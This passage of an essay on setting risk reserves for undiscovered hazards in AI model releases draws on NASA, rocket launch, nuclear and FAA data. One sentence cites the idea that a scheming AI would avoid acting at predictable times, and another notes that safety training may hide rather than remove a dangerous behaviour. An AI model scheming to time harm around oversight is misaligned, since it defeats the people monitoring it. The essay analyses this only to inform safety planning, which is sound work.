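Clustering makes the average even less useful. A single new ability, such as working unsupervised for days, might open several routes to harm at once. If missed classes arrive in groups of three, with one group for every ten points on average, the expected missed risk from a ten-point jump is the same as before. But the chance that the jump brings no missed classes rises from 5 percent with independent arrivals to 37 percent, and the chance that it brings at least six rises from 8 percent to 26 percent.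 A planner who wanted 95 percent confidence would have to reserve all 100 units.

A few severe hazards may also account for most of the average. Suppose nine missed classes in ten carry 1 unit of risk each and the tenth carries 91. The average is still 10 units, but there is a 35 percent chance that the first ten classes discovered include none of the severe ones. A planner who relied on those ten would set the amount per point at 0.3 units instead of 3 and hold 13 units for the large jump instead of 40.

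The space shuttle was a similar case. Benjamin and colleagues find that just before the Challenger accident, most of the shuttle's missed risk came from the two hazards that destroyed Challenger and Columbia. An average based on the shuttle's other hazards would have been far too low.

The constant arrival rate is also doubtful. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that it may be a good approximation for a scheming AI, which would avoid acting at predictable times. But that argument concerns when a catastrophe happens, so it doesn't show that new kinds of hazard become possible at an even pace as capability rises. If hazards come from combinations of capabilities, they would arrive faster as the number of capabilities grew, and an amount per point estimated from small jumps would be too low for large ones.

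### Hazards left over from earlier releases

So far we have assumed that, apart from the base, no hazards carry over from one release to the next. In practice a new model usually keeps its predecessor's capabilities, so a hazard that nobody found in the old model is probably still there in the new one.

Suppose each release adds 5 units of missed risk, and a share d of all missed risk is still undiscovered when the next release arrives. Then

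missed risk after a release = 5 + d × missed risk after the previous one

If d is 0.8, missed risk is 5 units after the first release, 9 after the second and 12.2 after the third. It goes on rising until people find as much between releases as each release adds, which happens at

5 / (1 − d)

The reserve needed therefore approaches 10 units if d is 0.5, 25 if d is 0.8, and 100, the whole target, if d is 0.95. The risk that people find becomes known risk, which engineers still have to deal with.

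In this model, a fixed reserve of 20 units is always enough if people find 50% of the missed risk between releases. If they find 20%, missed risk exceeds the reserve at the eighth release. If they find 5%, it exceeds the reserve at the fifth release. Every release could be the same size and look unremarkable to assessors comparing it with the one before.

The additive rule has the same problem. Its 3 units per point cover only the missed risk from the latest jump, so leftovers from earlier jumps have to fit within the base of 10 units. If every release is an ordinary three-point model, each adds 9 units of missed risk. With d at 0.5, the leftovers settle at 9 units and just fit. With d at 0.8, they settle at 36 units, and the reserve of 19 is less than half of the 45 units needed.

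### How fast rockets became safer

Rocket launches provide some data on how quickly people find and fix missed hazards. Benjamin and colleagues studied the space shuttle, the American Atlas and Delta rockets, and the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which they treat as one family. In each case the total probability of losing the vehicle or crew halved after about 40 flights, although the initial probabilities on the fitted curves ranged from 13 to 72 percent. The researchers attribute the shared rate of decline to every programme's policy of removing the cause of a failure as soon as it became apparent.

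A simpler comparison also shows a large improvement. Among 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, about 28 percent of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7 percent of all launches up to 1999.

If missed risk halves every 40 flights, each value of d corresponds to a number of flights between releases:

| Flights between releases | Share still undiscovered (d) | Missed risk after 10 releases | Missed risk in the long run |
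|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 | 0.8 | 22 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 40 | 100 |

Shortening the interval between jumps from 40 flights to 13 raises the long-run reserve from 10 units to 25. The reserve would rise by the same amount if the interval stayed at 40 flights and every jump brought two and a half times as much missed risk. Learning twice as fast has the same effect as waiting for twice as many flights. A planner who tracks the size of jumps but ignores how often they come and how fast people learn from them could therefore misjudge the reserve by a large factor.

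The figure of 40 flights is rough. It describes total risk, both known and missed, during the early period when missed risk was much larger. For some rockets, Benjamin and colleagues estimated the initial failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures, and analysts using other methods got both higher and lower results. The shuttle lost only two crews, so its curve comes from a risk model that analysts built after the Columbia accident and applied retroactively to each launch.

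The shuttle's known risk fell more slowly than its total risk, taking about 115 flights to halve on the fitted curve. Missed risk therefore made up a shrinking share of the total as flights accumulated, so a reserve of a constant percentage could not have been right for both the first flight and the hundredth. Dezfuli and colleagues describe a scheme in which the total limit would tighten as the margin shrinks, from a threshold for the first flights to a stricter goal for long-term operation.

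Progress was also uneven. The redesign after Challenger cut the shuttle's total risk by about 40 percent, according to Benjamin and colleagues. In 1998 NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank to comply with a directive from the US workplace safety agency. More debris then struck the orbiter, and total risk rose by about 80 percent. At the usual rate of decline, it would take about 34 flights to undo that increase.

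The foam change gave the shuttle no new capabilities, so a reserve based on capability would not have grown. The change also shows why adding 5 units per release is a simplification, since one minor alteration can outweigh the learning from many flights.

### What counts as learning for an AI model

AI has no agreed equivalent of a flight. A developer could count queries, months in use or tasks that agents complete, and each would measure the interval between the same two releases differently. A billion routine queries may reveal less about a rare hazard than a week of deliberate attempts to provoke it.

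Rocket engineers learned largely from visible failures. Worldwide, 390 of 4,378 launches failed between 1957 and 1999. AI developers cannot plan to learn about catastrophic hazards by waiting for catastrophes, so they depend on tests, minor incidents and imagination. If these reveal hazards more slowly than launch failures did, d will be higher for the same amount of use.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to speed up the part that relies on imagination. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes that have never happened, and separate insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. They cite as precedent an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

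Each round would turn an unimagined hazard into an imagined one, lowering d without anyone being harmed. Carpenter and colleagues expect the early rounds to offer the greatest benefits over less organised thinking. They also warn that people who have imagined many catastrophes may become overconfident and underestimate what they still haven't thought of. A planner who cut the reserve after every round could make that mistake.

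A hazard also counts as discovered only once the people who calculate known risk hear about it. The early findings that OpenAI's leaders overlooked before the Hugging Face attack would not have counted. A developer can therefore lower d without running more tests, by telling those people what its staff already know.

Learning may also slow down as systems become more complex. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* argues that computerised aircraft go through a longer period of early failures because engineers take longer to learn where the design falls short in operation. If the same is true of AI, a larger jump would increase the reserve both by adding more missed hazards and by making them harder to find. If the missed risk added by each release doubled from 5 units to 10 and d rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the long-run reserve would rise from 10 units to 50.

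## Reserves set as a multiple of known risk

The additive rule gives a three-point model a reserve of 19 units whether assessors have found 5 units of known risk in it or 75. A planner might suspect that assessors also missed more risk in a model with 75 known units than in one with 5. The multiplicative rule accounts for this possibility by estimating missed risk as known risk times the margin ratio M.

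The second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) gives an example in which the maximum tolerable probability of loss is 1 in 100 and planners believe that missed risk is four times known risk. Total risk is then five times known risk, so the designers must get known risk down to 1 in 500. On the 100-unit scale, this limits known risk to 20 units and leaves a reserve of 80. NASA sizes its cost reserves to be enough with 70 percent confidence, but the handbook uses a best estimate for this ratio, on the grounds that missed risk is too uncertain to justify a high-confidence figure.

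NASA still uses this form. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the cost of an imaginary mission. The customer accepts a 10 percent chance of exceeding the budget. Analysts think that missed risk could be as much as half of known risk, and they expect up to three significant known risks. Each known risk may therefore contribute at most 10/(1.5 × 3), or about 2.2 percentage points, to that chance. M, the ratio of missed to known risk, is 0.5 here and 4 in the earlier case, so the multiplicative rule settles little until the planner has a value for M.

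### Why missed risk might follow known risk

Benjamin and colleagues (2016) argue that the ratio of missed to known risk tracks features of a programme, such as time pressure and new technology, better than the absolute amount of missed risk does. Their reason is that the changes engineers make after an accident can also protect against other hazards. After the loss of Columbia, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit to find foam damage that astronauts might need to repair, and the photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids and orbital debris. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, engineers made the control-room instruments clearer, which helps operators with many kinds of fault. If measures against one hazard usually protect against others, work on known hazards will also reduce missed risk, and the ratio may hold steady while both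 fall.

In the Columbia case, a fix for a hazard that NASA had underestimated also reduced one that it already took seriously. The argument for the ratio depends on the reverse, that fixes for known hazards also reduce missed ones. That probably would have happened if NASA had introduced the inspections earlier because of orbital debris, since they could also have revealed foam damage. But these examples only show that one measure can protect against several hazards. For the ratio to stay constant, missed risk has to fall by the same percentage as known risk, and over the shuttle's life missed risk fell faster. Total risk was about 5 times known risk before the 25th flight and about 3 times before the 87th.

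The handbook makes a more modest claim, that using a ratio "simplifies the process", and offers a more direct comparison. Early in their histories, the Atlas rocket's total risk and known risk were each about five times the shuttle's, so the two systems had about the same ratio even though Atlas had about five times as much missed risk. This would be good support for using a ratio if the reading of the data were secure, but Benjamin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the handbook, put total risk at 3 times known risk for Atlas and 5 times for the shuttle. Even on those figures, the margin ratios differ only by a factor of two, so the ratio still varies less than the amount of missed risk. However, two launch systems are not many to generalise from.

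### Estimates from rockets and reactors

Benjamin and colleagues estimated total risk divided by known risk for four cases, shown here with the matching margin ratios.

| System | Total risk ÷ known risk | Margin ratio M | Reserve as a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, early launches | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Space shuttle, before the 25th flight | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Molniya/Soyuz, early launches | 10 | 9 | 90% |
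| Early nuclear power | 4 to 10 | 3 to 9 | 75 to 90% |

They consider a margin ratio of 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience.

For the shuttle, they started from the post-Columbia risk model. One of the researchers then replaced the probabilities of the two hazards that had destroyed shuttles with present-day values, to represent what a detailed assessment would have found before either accident. At the first flight, total risk was 1 in 12 and known risk was 1 in 42, a ratio of about 3.5. The method counts only the hazards that accidents exposed as missed. If the later model also left out hazards that never caused an accident, the true ratio was higher.

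The detailed assessment in this comparison is hypothetical, and real assessments from the time varied widely. In 1982 a contractor used engineering judgement to estimate the probability of losing a crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another analyst, who relied more on failure data, estimated about 1 in 35. Compared with a total risk of 1 in 12, the first estimate was too low by a factor of roughly 80 to 800, and the second by a factor of about 3. A ratio is therefore meaningful only for a particular standard of assessment. Benjamin and colleagues say their ratios do not apply when the analysis of known risk knowingly leaves out important sources of risk. That is a serious obstacle to using the ratios for AI, where most developers do not estimate probabilities of harm.

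The rocket estimates have a different weakness, which is that the researchers had to infer known risk from failure rates later in each programme. Most launch programmes, including all the earlier ones, never had a probabilistic risk assessment. Atlas had its first ten failures within 19 launches, a rate of 53 percent, and its failure rate eventually fell by a factor of nearly 5. The researchers attribute a factor of about 1.6 to gradual reductions in known risk and the remaining factor of 3 to the removal of hazards that had been missed. Total risk at the start would have been nearly 5 times known risk if known risk had not fallen at all, but only 1.6 times if it had fallen by a factor of 3. Without an assessment from the period, nobody can check this split.

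For ground equipment and aircraft, Benjamin and colleagues simply assume that better technology accounts for a factor of 2. Early failure rates for one group of hydro-mechanical devices were 12 times the mature rate, and dividing by 2 puts total risk at 6 times known risk. For US Army equipment such as helicopters and radar, early rates were up to 6 times the mature rate, which puts total risk at up to 3 times known risk.

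Inferring known risk from a mature system's performance also assumes that people eventually find nearly every source of risk. Youngblood and Dezfuli call the idea that a risk assessment describes the mature system "a hope, rather than an insight". Some missed risk may be inherent in the design, and every modification can introduce new ways to fail. If a third of what the researchers counted as Atlas's known risk came from causes that nobody had identified, total risk was 4.5 times known risk, not 3 times.

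The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a US commercial nuclear reactor would have a core-melt accident once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, reactors worldwide had operated for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 years, or 4 times the estimated rate. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 years, when the rate was 10 times the estimate.

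Three accidents are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. If accidents occur independently, a 95 percent confidence interval for the lower figure runs from about 0.8 to 12, so the data are consistent with the forecast. The higher figure comes from a period that contains two of the three accidents, which exaggerates the early rate if the researchers chose the period for that reason. The forecast also covered only American reactors, and only one of the three accidents happened in the United States.

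These estimates make it plausible that missed risk often exceeds known risk in a new and complex system. A planner can't use them to choose between a multiple of 2 and a multiple of 4, although going from 2 to 4 lowers the limit on known risk from 33 units to 20. The handbook presents its values as an illustration of a method and says that other readings of the data may be equally valid.

### Estimating the total first

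A planner can also approach missed risk from the other end, by judging the total and subtracting what the analysis found. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, take this route. Experts judge how likely a system is to fail from any cause by looking at similar systems. Analysts separately estimate the known risk K. If A is the actual risk from all causes and U the missed risk, then

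A = K + U − K × U

The last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both a known and an unknown cause occur. It is negligible for small probabilities, but it matters in their example. Solving for U gives

U = (A − K) / (1 − K)

In the example, experts expect a total failure probability of 0.3 and the analysis finds 0.1. The formula gives a missed risk of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Everett and Dezfuli treat both inputs as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the total and 0.05 for the known risk, and run a simulation with 10,000 trials. The missed risk then has a mean of about 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The margin ratio is 0.23/0.1, or 2.3.

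Everett and Dezfuli make separate assumptions about how known and missed risk are related in their formula and their simulation. The formula treats the failures themselves as independent, on the grounds that engineers understand the known causes well enough that an undiscovered cause is probably unrelated to them. The simulation requires an assumption about whether errors in the two risk estimates are correlated. Analysts who have underestimated known risk may also have underestimated missed risk if both errors come from something general, such as a badly run safety programme, though the errors might be unrelated if the unknown hazards have nothing in common with the known ones. The published example assumes total correlation, partly because it makes the mathematics much simpler.

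Assuming independence instead would barely change the average, to 0.22, but missed risk would need a standard deviation of about 0.10 to produce the same spread in the total. A planner who wanted 95 percent confidence would then allow for a missed risk of roughly 0.41 instead of 0.35. The assumption therefore matters little to a planner who uses best estimates and more to one who wants every release to stay within its target.

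A higher known risk can also lower the estimate of missed risk under subtraction and raise it under multiplication. Suppose the analysis had found a known risk of 0.2 instead of 0.1. If the experts' total stays at 0.3, missed risk drops to 0.125, because the analysts have accounted for more of the same total. If the planner keeps a margin ratio of 2.3, missed risk doubles to 0.46. Subtraction is right if known risk is higher because the analysts searched more thoroughly, and multiplication is right if it is higher because the system is more dangerous than anyone expected.

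Everett and Dezfuli handle this by using the analysis to update the experts' estimate of total risk. They introduce a completeness factor, the share of total risk that the analysis has found, which averages 0.3 in the example. A known risk of 0.1 then suggests a total of 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, close to the experts' estimate. A known risk of 0.2 would suggest 0.67 and raise the estimate. The size of the increase depends on how confident the planner is in the experts' judgement and in the completeness factor. A completeness factor of 0.3 is equivalent to a margin ratio of 2.3, so someone still has to estimate the ratio, but the method combines that estimate with other evidence.

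The method depends on having similar systems to learn from. Everett and Dezfuli note that the failure rates of launch vehicles have levelled off at around 1 in 200, so a new design is unlikely to do better than 1 in 500. They think engineers can usually make such judgements because most engineered systems evolve gradually. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. For a small update, a planner could at least start from the estimate for the previous model, but after a large capability jump there are fewer similar systems to learn from.

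When evidence is thin, Everett and Dezfuli recommend starting from a deliberately vague probability distribution and updating it. Youngblood and Dezfuli warn that even a vague starting distribution influences the answer until there is a great deal of data. Suppose assessors find 20 units of known risk in a new model and have little other evidence to update on. A planner who initially expects a total of 40 units will infer about 20 units of missed risk, while one who initially expects 200 will infer about 180.

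### When a fix covers only one hazard

Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails for narrow fixes, which do not change the missed hazards. In those cases, the multiplicative rule gives a badly wrong answer.

Suppose a model has 20 units of known risk and its planner uses a margin ratio of 4. The planner estimates missed risk at 80 units and total risk at 100, which is exactly the target. Engineers then halve the known risk with a narrow fix. If the missed risk really was 80 units, the total is now 90, but a planner who keeps the ratio at 4 estimates missed risk at 40 and the total at 50.

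The developer now appears to have 50 units to spare. Suppose it uses them on new features that add 10 units of known risk and 40 of missed risk. The estimate returns to 100, but the actual total is 140.

The size of the error depends on how much wider the fix is than its target. If a fix removes a share a of known risk and a share b of missed risk, the new estimate is too low by

U × (a − b)

where U is the missed risk before the fix. In the example that is 80 × 0.5, or 40 units. If the fix had also removed a quarter of the missed risk, the error would be 20. The formula also means that the same narrow fix does the most damage to the estimate when missed risk is large, which is when a planner would choose a high ratio.

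If the reserve is set at 4 times the known risk, each unit of known risk a developer removes lowers the total estimate by 5 units, whether the fix is broad or narrow. If narrow fixes are cheaper, the rule gives developers a reason to prefer them.

A planner can avoid the error by keeping the estimate of missed risk at 80 units after a fix, and lowering it only on evidence that the fix also works on hazards it wasn't designed for. One way to get such evidence is to withhold some known hazards from the engineers designing the fix, then check whether it reduces those too. A positive result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because known hazards may resemble one another more than they resemble unknown ones.

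Incomplete assessments cause the same problem. If assessors overlook a hazard that accounts for 10 of the 20 known units, the estimate drops from 100 to 50 although the model is no safer. Conversely, if a careful search finds a previously missed hazard of 10 units, known risk rises to 30 and missed risk falls to 70, so the actual total is still 100. But with the ratio fixed at 4, the estimate rises to 150 and the release fails.

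To correct for this, the planner would have to lower the ratio to about 2.3 after the search. But an unexpected discovery can also be a sign that the list was worse than anyone thought, which would justify part of the increase. A planner who sees only the new total for known risk can't tell which has happened, so the developer would have to report how the assessors found each hazard and how hard they looked.

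### A ratio that compounds with capability

A constant ratio gives a fixed fraction, so a planner who expects missed risk to outgrow known risk has to let the ratio rise with the capability jump. Suppose it starts at 0.25 and doubles every 3 index points. For a jump of g points,

M = 0.25 × 2^(g/3)

| Release | Margin ratio M | Reserve (units) | Limit on known risk (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small update (1 point) | 0.31 | 24 | 76 |
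| Ordinary new model (3 points) | 0.5 | 33 | 67 |
| Large jump (10 points) | 2.5 | 72 | 28 |

Under this rule, the reserve for the large jump is 72 units, compared with 40 under the additive rule and 20 under the fixed rule. Unlike the additive reserve, it never reaches the whole target, but at 30 points it leaves less than half a unit for known risk.

Greater capability could make every hazard more severe. A more capable model could turn a contained cyberattack into a national one, for instance, so more of the things that go wrong would count as catastrophes. This supports compounding growth only if severity rises more for missed hazards than for known ones. If it rises by the same proportion for both, the ratio between them doesn't change, and a planner who raised it would count the greater severity twice.

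The ratio of missed to known risk rises only if something holds known risk down while missed risk grows, and safety work can do this. Say the last model had 40 units of known risk and 10 of missed risk. After a ten-point jump, every hazard is ten times as risky, so without new safeguards the new model would have 400 and 100. If engineers add narrow safeguards that bring known risk back to 40 but leave missed risk at 100, the ratio is 2.5, as the compounding rule predicts. The rule correctly rejects this release. Responding with more narrow fixes would be unsafe, because the release would pass once known risk reached 28, even though the actual total would be 128.

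If the engineers used broad safeguards instead, missed risk would fall from 100 back to 10 as known risk fell. The ratio would return to 0.25, and the actual total would be 50, half the target. The compounding rule would still estimate the total at about 141 and block the release.

Compounding also overstates missed risk when a jump is concentrated in one area. Suppose a model improves mainly at coding, and only 2 of the 10 units of missed risk involve cyberattacks. If those 2 units grow tenfold and the other 8 stay the same, missed risk is 28 units. With known risk held at 40, the ratio is 0.7 and the right reserve is 41 units, not 72. Growth must slow eventually in any case, because the target limits the probability of catastrophe, and that probability doesn't rise when a hazard that would already be catastrophic becomes more severe.

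Records from small releases would do little to show whether the ratio compounds. A ratio that also starts at 0.25 and reaches 0.5 at three points, but grows in a straight line, would give the small update a reserve of 25 units instead of 24, a difference too small to detect. It would give the large jump 52 units instead of 72. The assumed doubling interval matters even more, since doubling every 5 points would give the large jump 50 units and doubling every 2 points would give it 89.

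The rocket and reactor estimates cannot be used to set the interval either, because none of them relates the ratio to a measured increase in capability. At most, they suggest the ratio at which a planner should start to doubt the formula. The compounding ratio passes 9 for a jump of about 15.5 points. Benjamin and colleagues use 9 only for new technology built under extreme time pressure by organisations that put schedule or cost well ahead of safety.

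## Reserves weighted by novelty, and how novelty can be measured

Benjamin and colleagues treat haste and a low priority for safety as conditions for their highest margin ratio, although neither is a capability. A novelty-weighted rule similarly bases the reserve on several features of a release, of which the capability jump is only one. Haste isn't novel in itself, but it leaves people less time to find out what is novel about a release.

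### NASA's table of conditions

Benjamin and colleagues suggest a margin ratio for each of six sets of conditions. The reserves in the second column are based on a total target of 100 units.

| Margin ratio | Reserve | Technology | Time pressure | Management | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | At least 125 cycles of operation, with risk levelled off | Not specified | Not specified | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights |
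| About 1 | 50 | Nothing significantly new | Mild at most | Safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | 67 | New, or scaled beyond experience | At least moderate | Cost and schedule at least equal to safety; tends to be hierarchical | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | 67 | New, or scaled beyond experience | Significant | Safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive | Shuttle, if later improvements had been in place |
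| About 4 | 80 | New, or scaled beyond experience | Significant | Cost or schedule at least equal to safety; tends to be hierarchical | Shuttle as it flew, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | 90 | New, or scaled well beyond experience | Extreme | Cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights |

A planner can use a ratio of 0, and so hold no reserve, only if the same system, or an equivalent one, has a long record and its risk has stopped falling. Even then, holding no reserve may be slightly too lenient. Extending the curves that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the shuttle gives a missed risk of about 0.3 times known risk after 125 flights, which would call for a reserve of 24 units.

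A ratio of 1 applies to a new system that contains little new technology and comes from an unhurried organisation that puts safety first. Even in these favourable conditions, half the target goes to the reserve. "New technology" also covers familiar parts joined in a new way and familiar designs scaled up beyond what engineers understand.

The table gives a ratio of 2 for two situations. One is Atlas, which had moderate time pressure and managers who gave cost and schedule at least as much weight as safety. The other is a hypothetical shuttle programme with more time pressure but better management. Benjamin and colleagues' 2014 version of the table described this as the shuttle if managers had made safety their top priority. The later version refers instead to the improvements NASA made after losing Columbia. The ratio stayed at 2 although its justification changed, which suggests that it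 is more a judgement than a measurement.

The real shuttle gets a ratio of 4. It differs from the imaginary one only in management, so on these figures poor management doubles the missed risk and cuts the limit on known risk from 33 units to 20. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in a rush early in the Cold War, get the highest ratio, 9.

### What the table cannot separate

These rows don't show how much new technology adds by itself, because moving from a ratio of 1 to either ratio of 2 adds both new technology and time pressure. If technology, time pressure, priorities and management style each had just two levels, there would be 16 combinations, and the table covers five for new systems.

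The wording of the Atlas row adds to the difficulty. After listing the poor management conditions, it continues "but with a design philosophy that does involve significantly new technology". The "but" suggests that "does" should be "does not". With that change, poor management or new technology alone would give 2, and both together would give 4. As printed, the Atlas row differs from the shuttle's mainly by having less time pressure. But the printed wording fits Atlas, which engineers designed from scratch.

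The shuttle counts against the view that new technology matters most. Benjamin and colleagues describe its technology as fairly mature, because the launch vehicle drew heavily on the Titan rocket and engineers extensively tested new features, such as the ceramic heat tiles, before anyone flew. Yet the shuttle's margin ratio was 4, compared with 2 for Atlas. A planner who ranked the two by how new their technology was would have given Atlas the larger reserve.

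There is separate evidence that haste matters. In CREAM, a method for estimating human error, a constant shortage of time makes mistakes five times as likely. Poor training, too many simultaneous goals and poor teamwork can each have an equally large effect on some kinds of task. These multipliers apply only to human error, which is one part of missed risk.

Poor oversight alone can cause a loss. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter failed in 1999 because one organisation wrote its software for metric units while another entered data in imperial ones. Neither system of units was new, and no measure of the spacecraft's performance would have exposed the mismatch.

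In their conclusions, Benjamin and colleagues single out pressure to meet over-optimistic schedules and budgets among the factors that increase missed risk. A rule for AI that ignored how a developer works would therefore omit the factor they emphasise most. Including it is difficult because outsiders can rarely see how rushed a team was or whether its managers listened to objections, whereas capability scores are often public.

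### Atlas and Delta

The comparison between Atlas and Delta comes closest to isolating the effect of new technology. Delta's designers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Three of Atlas's first five launches failed, compared with one of Delta's first five. Up to 1999, Atlas had failed on 39 of 297 launches (13 percent) and Delta on 14 of 271 (5 percent).

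Delta started well because engineers had already found most of the missed hazards through Thor's failures. Thor failed on 5 of 10 launches in its first year, about the same rate as Atlas's early launches.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that Delta's total risk at its first flight was roughly equal to its known risk, which implies a margin ratio near 0. But in their table they cite Delta as the basis for a ratio of about 1, and they don't explain the discrepancy. On a 100-unit target, that is the difference between no reserve and a reserve of 50. Rounding up would be sensible caution, since few new systems inherit as much as Delta did, but it would make the lowest ratio for a new system a policy choice.

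The comparison is also confounded, because Atlas's developers were also under moderately strong time pressure. Benjamin and colleagues add that thorough testing before the first flight can find many of the faults in a new design that would otherwise appear in use. In their view, inherited technology reduces missed risk only when a programme handles the other factors badly.

An AI model made by further training an existing one resembles Delta in some ways. If many people have used the original, they have probably found many of its faults. But Delta's engineers could replace a bad component and leave the rest alone, whereas further training can change behaviour the developer did not mean to touch. Assessors may therefore learn less about the new model from experience with the old one than they learned about Delta from Thor's launches.

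### How US regulators rate a new rocket

Launch regulators also have to estimate risk for systems with almost no history. To license a launch, the FAA needs an estimate of how likely the rocket is to fail, because debris could hit people on the ground.

In 2000 the FAA proposed a fixed rule that assumed a failure probability of 31 percent for every new rocket's first 15 flights and 10 percent for the next 15. After that, the rocket's own record would count. Its 2005 *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* calls that method rigid and offers a more flexible one, partly because new rockets differed greatly. On the first two flights of new rockets between 1980 and 2002, developers who had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18.

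The guide's starting estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Analysts take the record of similar rockets, calculate a range that has a 60 percent chance of containing the true failure rate, and use the top of the range. The resulting estimate is about 86 percent for the inexperienced developers and about 40 percent for the experienced ones. A larger sample would narrow the range. If experienced developers had failed in 50 of 180 attempts, the same proportion as in the actual record, their starting estimate would be about 31 percent. The allowance for uncertainty therefore shrinks as evidence accumulates, and nobody has to choose a new margin.

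The current US regulation, section 450.131 of the online federal rules (eCFR), keeps this approach. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for all earlier flights of vehicles developed and launched "in similar circumstances". Once the rocket has completed two flights, the estimate must also account for its own record.

The FAA's draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, addresses what makes circumstances similar. Analysts can give each earlier flight a weight between 0 (irrelevant) and 1 (equivalent). The draft lists eight examples of changes large enough to reduce the weight of a rocket's own past flights, including a significant increase in performance, a new type of propulsion, a switch from piloted to autonomous control, a new developer, and a combination of proven stages that have never flown together. Minor refinements and repairs after accidents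 usually don't count.

The closest equivalent of a capability jump is therefore one of several considerations. The last example has a parallel in AI, since a developer can connect a well-understood model to well-understood tools and get a system that nobody has tested.

The FAA example also shows that the data may support only a few grades of novelty. The agency divided new operators flying new rockets into three groups, based on whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new.

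| Group | Failures in first two flights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Medium | 4 of 27 | 15% |
| Low | 5 of 26 | 19% |

The medium group did slightly better than the low one, and the FAA concludes the two are not distinct enough to justify separate categories. Analysts with data from 67 flights, where failures were visible, could support only two grades of risk, so a planner with no record of AI catastrophes should hesitate before using five or ten grades.

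Operators also have a test for noticing when their method has gone wrong. If P is the failure probability they predicted for the latest flight to fail, they should consider revising the method when the number of flights since the previous failure is less than

1 / (1.5 × P)

If the predicted failure rate is 5 percent, two failures fewer than about 13 flights apart would trigger a review. AI planners could similarly use lesser incidents, reviewing the margin ratio whenever missed hazards turn up much sooner than the ratio implied.

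These rules estimate the probability of failure from all causes, so they do not produce a margin ratio directly. They also depend on dozens of first flights with observable outcomes. The burden of proof is the main part that carries over to AI. An operator can set aside the poor record of similar rockets only after its own rocket has flown enough to show a real difference.

### When new software replaces old

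Software developers can often make the stronger claim that the new version is at least as good as the one it replaces. Some regulators accept versions of this argument. A simplified US approval process for medical devices requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave the railway at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much confidence such a claim justifies.

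Suppose the old program fails with a known probability p each time someone calls on it, and an assessor has confidence c that the new program is no worse. The assessor knows nothing else about it. In the worst case, the new program's expected probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p) × c

If c is 1, this comes to p, the old program's failure rate, so an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse still can't assume on that basis that it is better. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the assessor is 99 percent confident, the worst case is about 1.1 percent, or 11 times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1 percent of doubt, because the worst case assumes that if the new version is worse, it fails every time. To keep the worst case within twice the old rate, the assessor would have to be 99.9 percent confident.

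Littlewood and colleagues give a related formula for programs that pass every test. Under this formula, ten tests lower the worst case from 1.1 percent to about 0.14 percent, because a program that always fails would not have passed any. But the formula assumes that the tests represent real use and that a failure would be visible. Neither assumption is safe for a hazard nobody has thought of, so successful tests should shrink the allowance for a badly broken model much faster than the reserve for unknown hazards.

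Littlewood and colleagues also find that the old program's record can mislead an assessor who is certain that the new one is no worse. For example, suppose the old program was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. The developer improves it so that, if it was faulty, it now fails once in 100 uses. An assessor then runs ten tests and sees no failures.

Using the odds for the old program, the assessor would conclude that a fault was almost impossible, because a program that fails half the time would hardly ever pass ten tests. The expected failure rate would be 0.05 percent. But a program that fails once in 100 uses passes ten tests about 90 percent of the time, so the tests have barely reduced the chance of a fault. The correct figure is 0.47 percent, almost ten times as high.

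The new program is safer than the old one before testing, but the same clean test result is less reassuring for the new program. Safety training could have this effect on an AI model if it makes a dangerous behaviour rarer without removing it. A developer might then have good reason to believe the new model is an improvement and still need a larger margin than the old model's test results would suggest.

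### A novelty weight for AI

These precedents suggest that a novelty weight for AI would need five features. The selection is illustrative, and nobody has tested whether the features predict missed hazards.

| Feature of the release | What the old hazard list may lack | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | Harms that earlier models were too weak to cause | A large increase in a rocket's performance |
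| New tools or autonomy | Harms that arise when the model acts through other software | Autonomous control, or proven stages joined for the first time |
| New training method | New tendencies in a model of similar ability | A new type of propulsion |
| Wider deployment | Uses and users that testers didn't consider | A design forced to work in a wider range of conditions |
| Tests that no longer discriminate | Differences that the old tests cannot reveal | Equipment that engineers cannot test to destruction |

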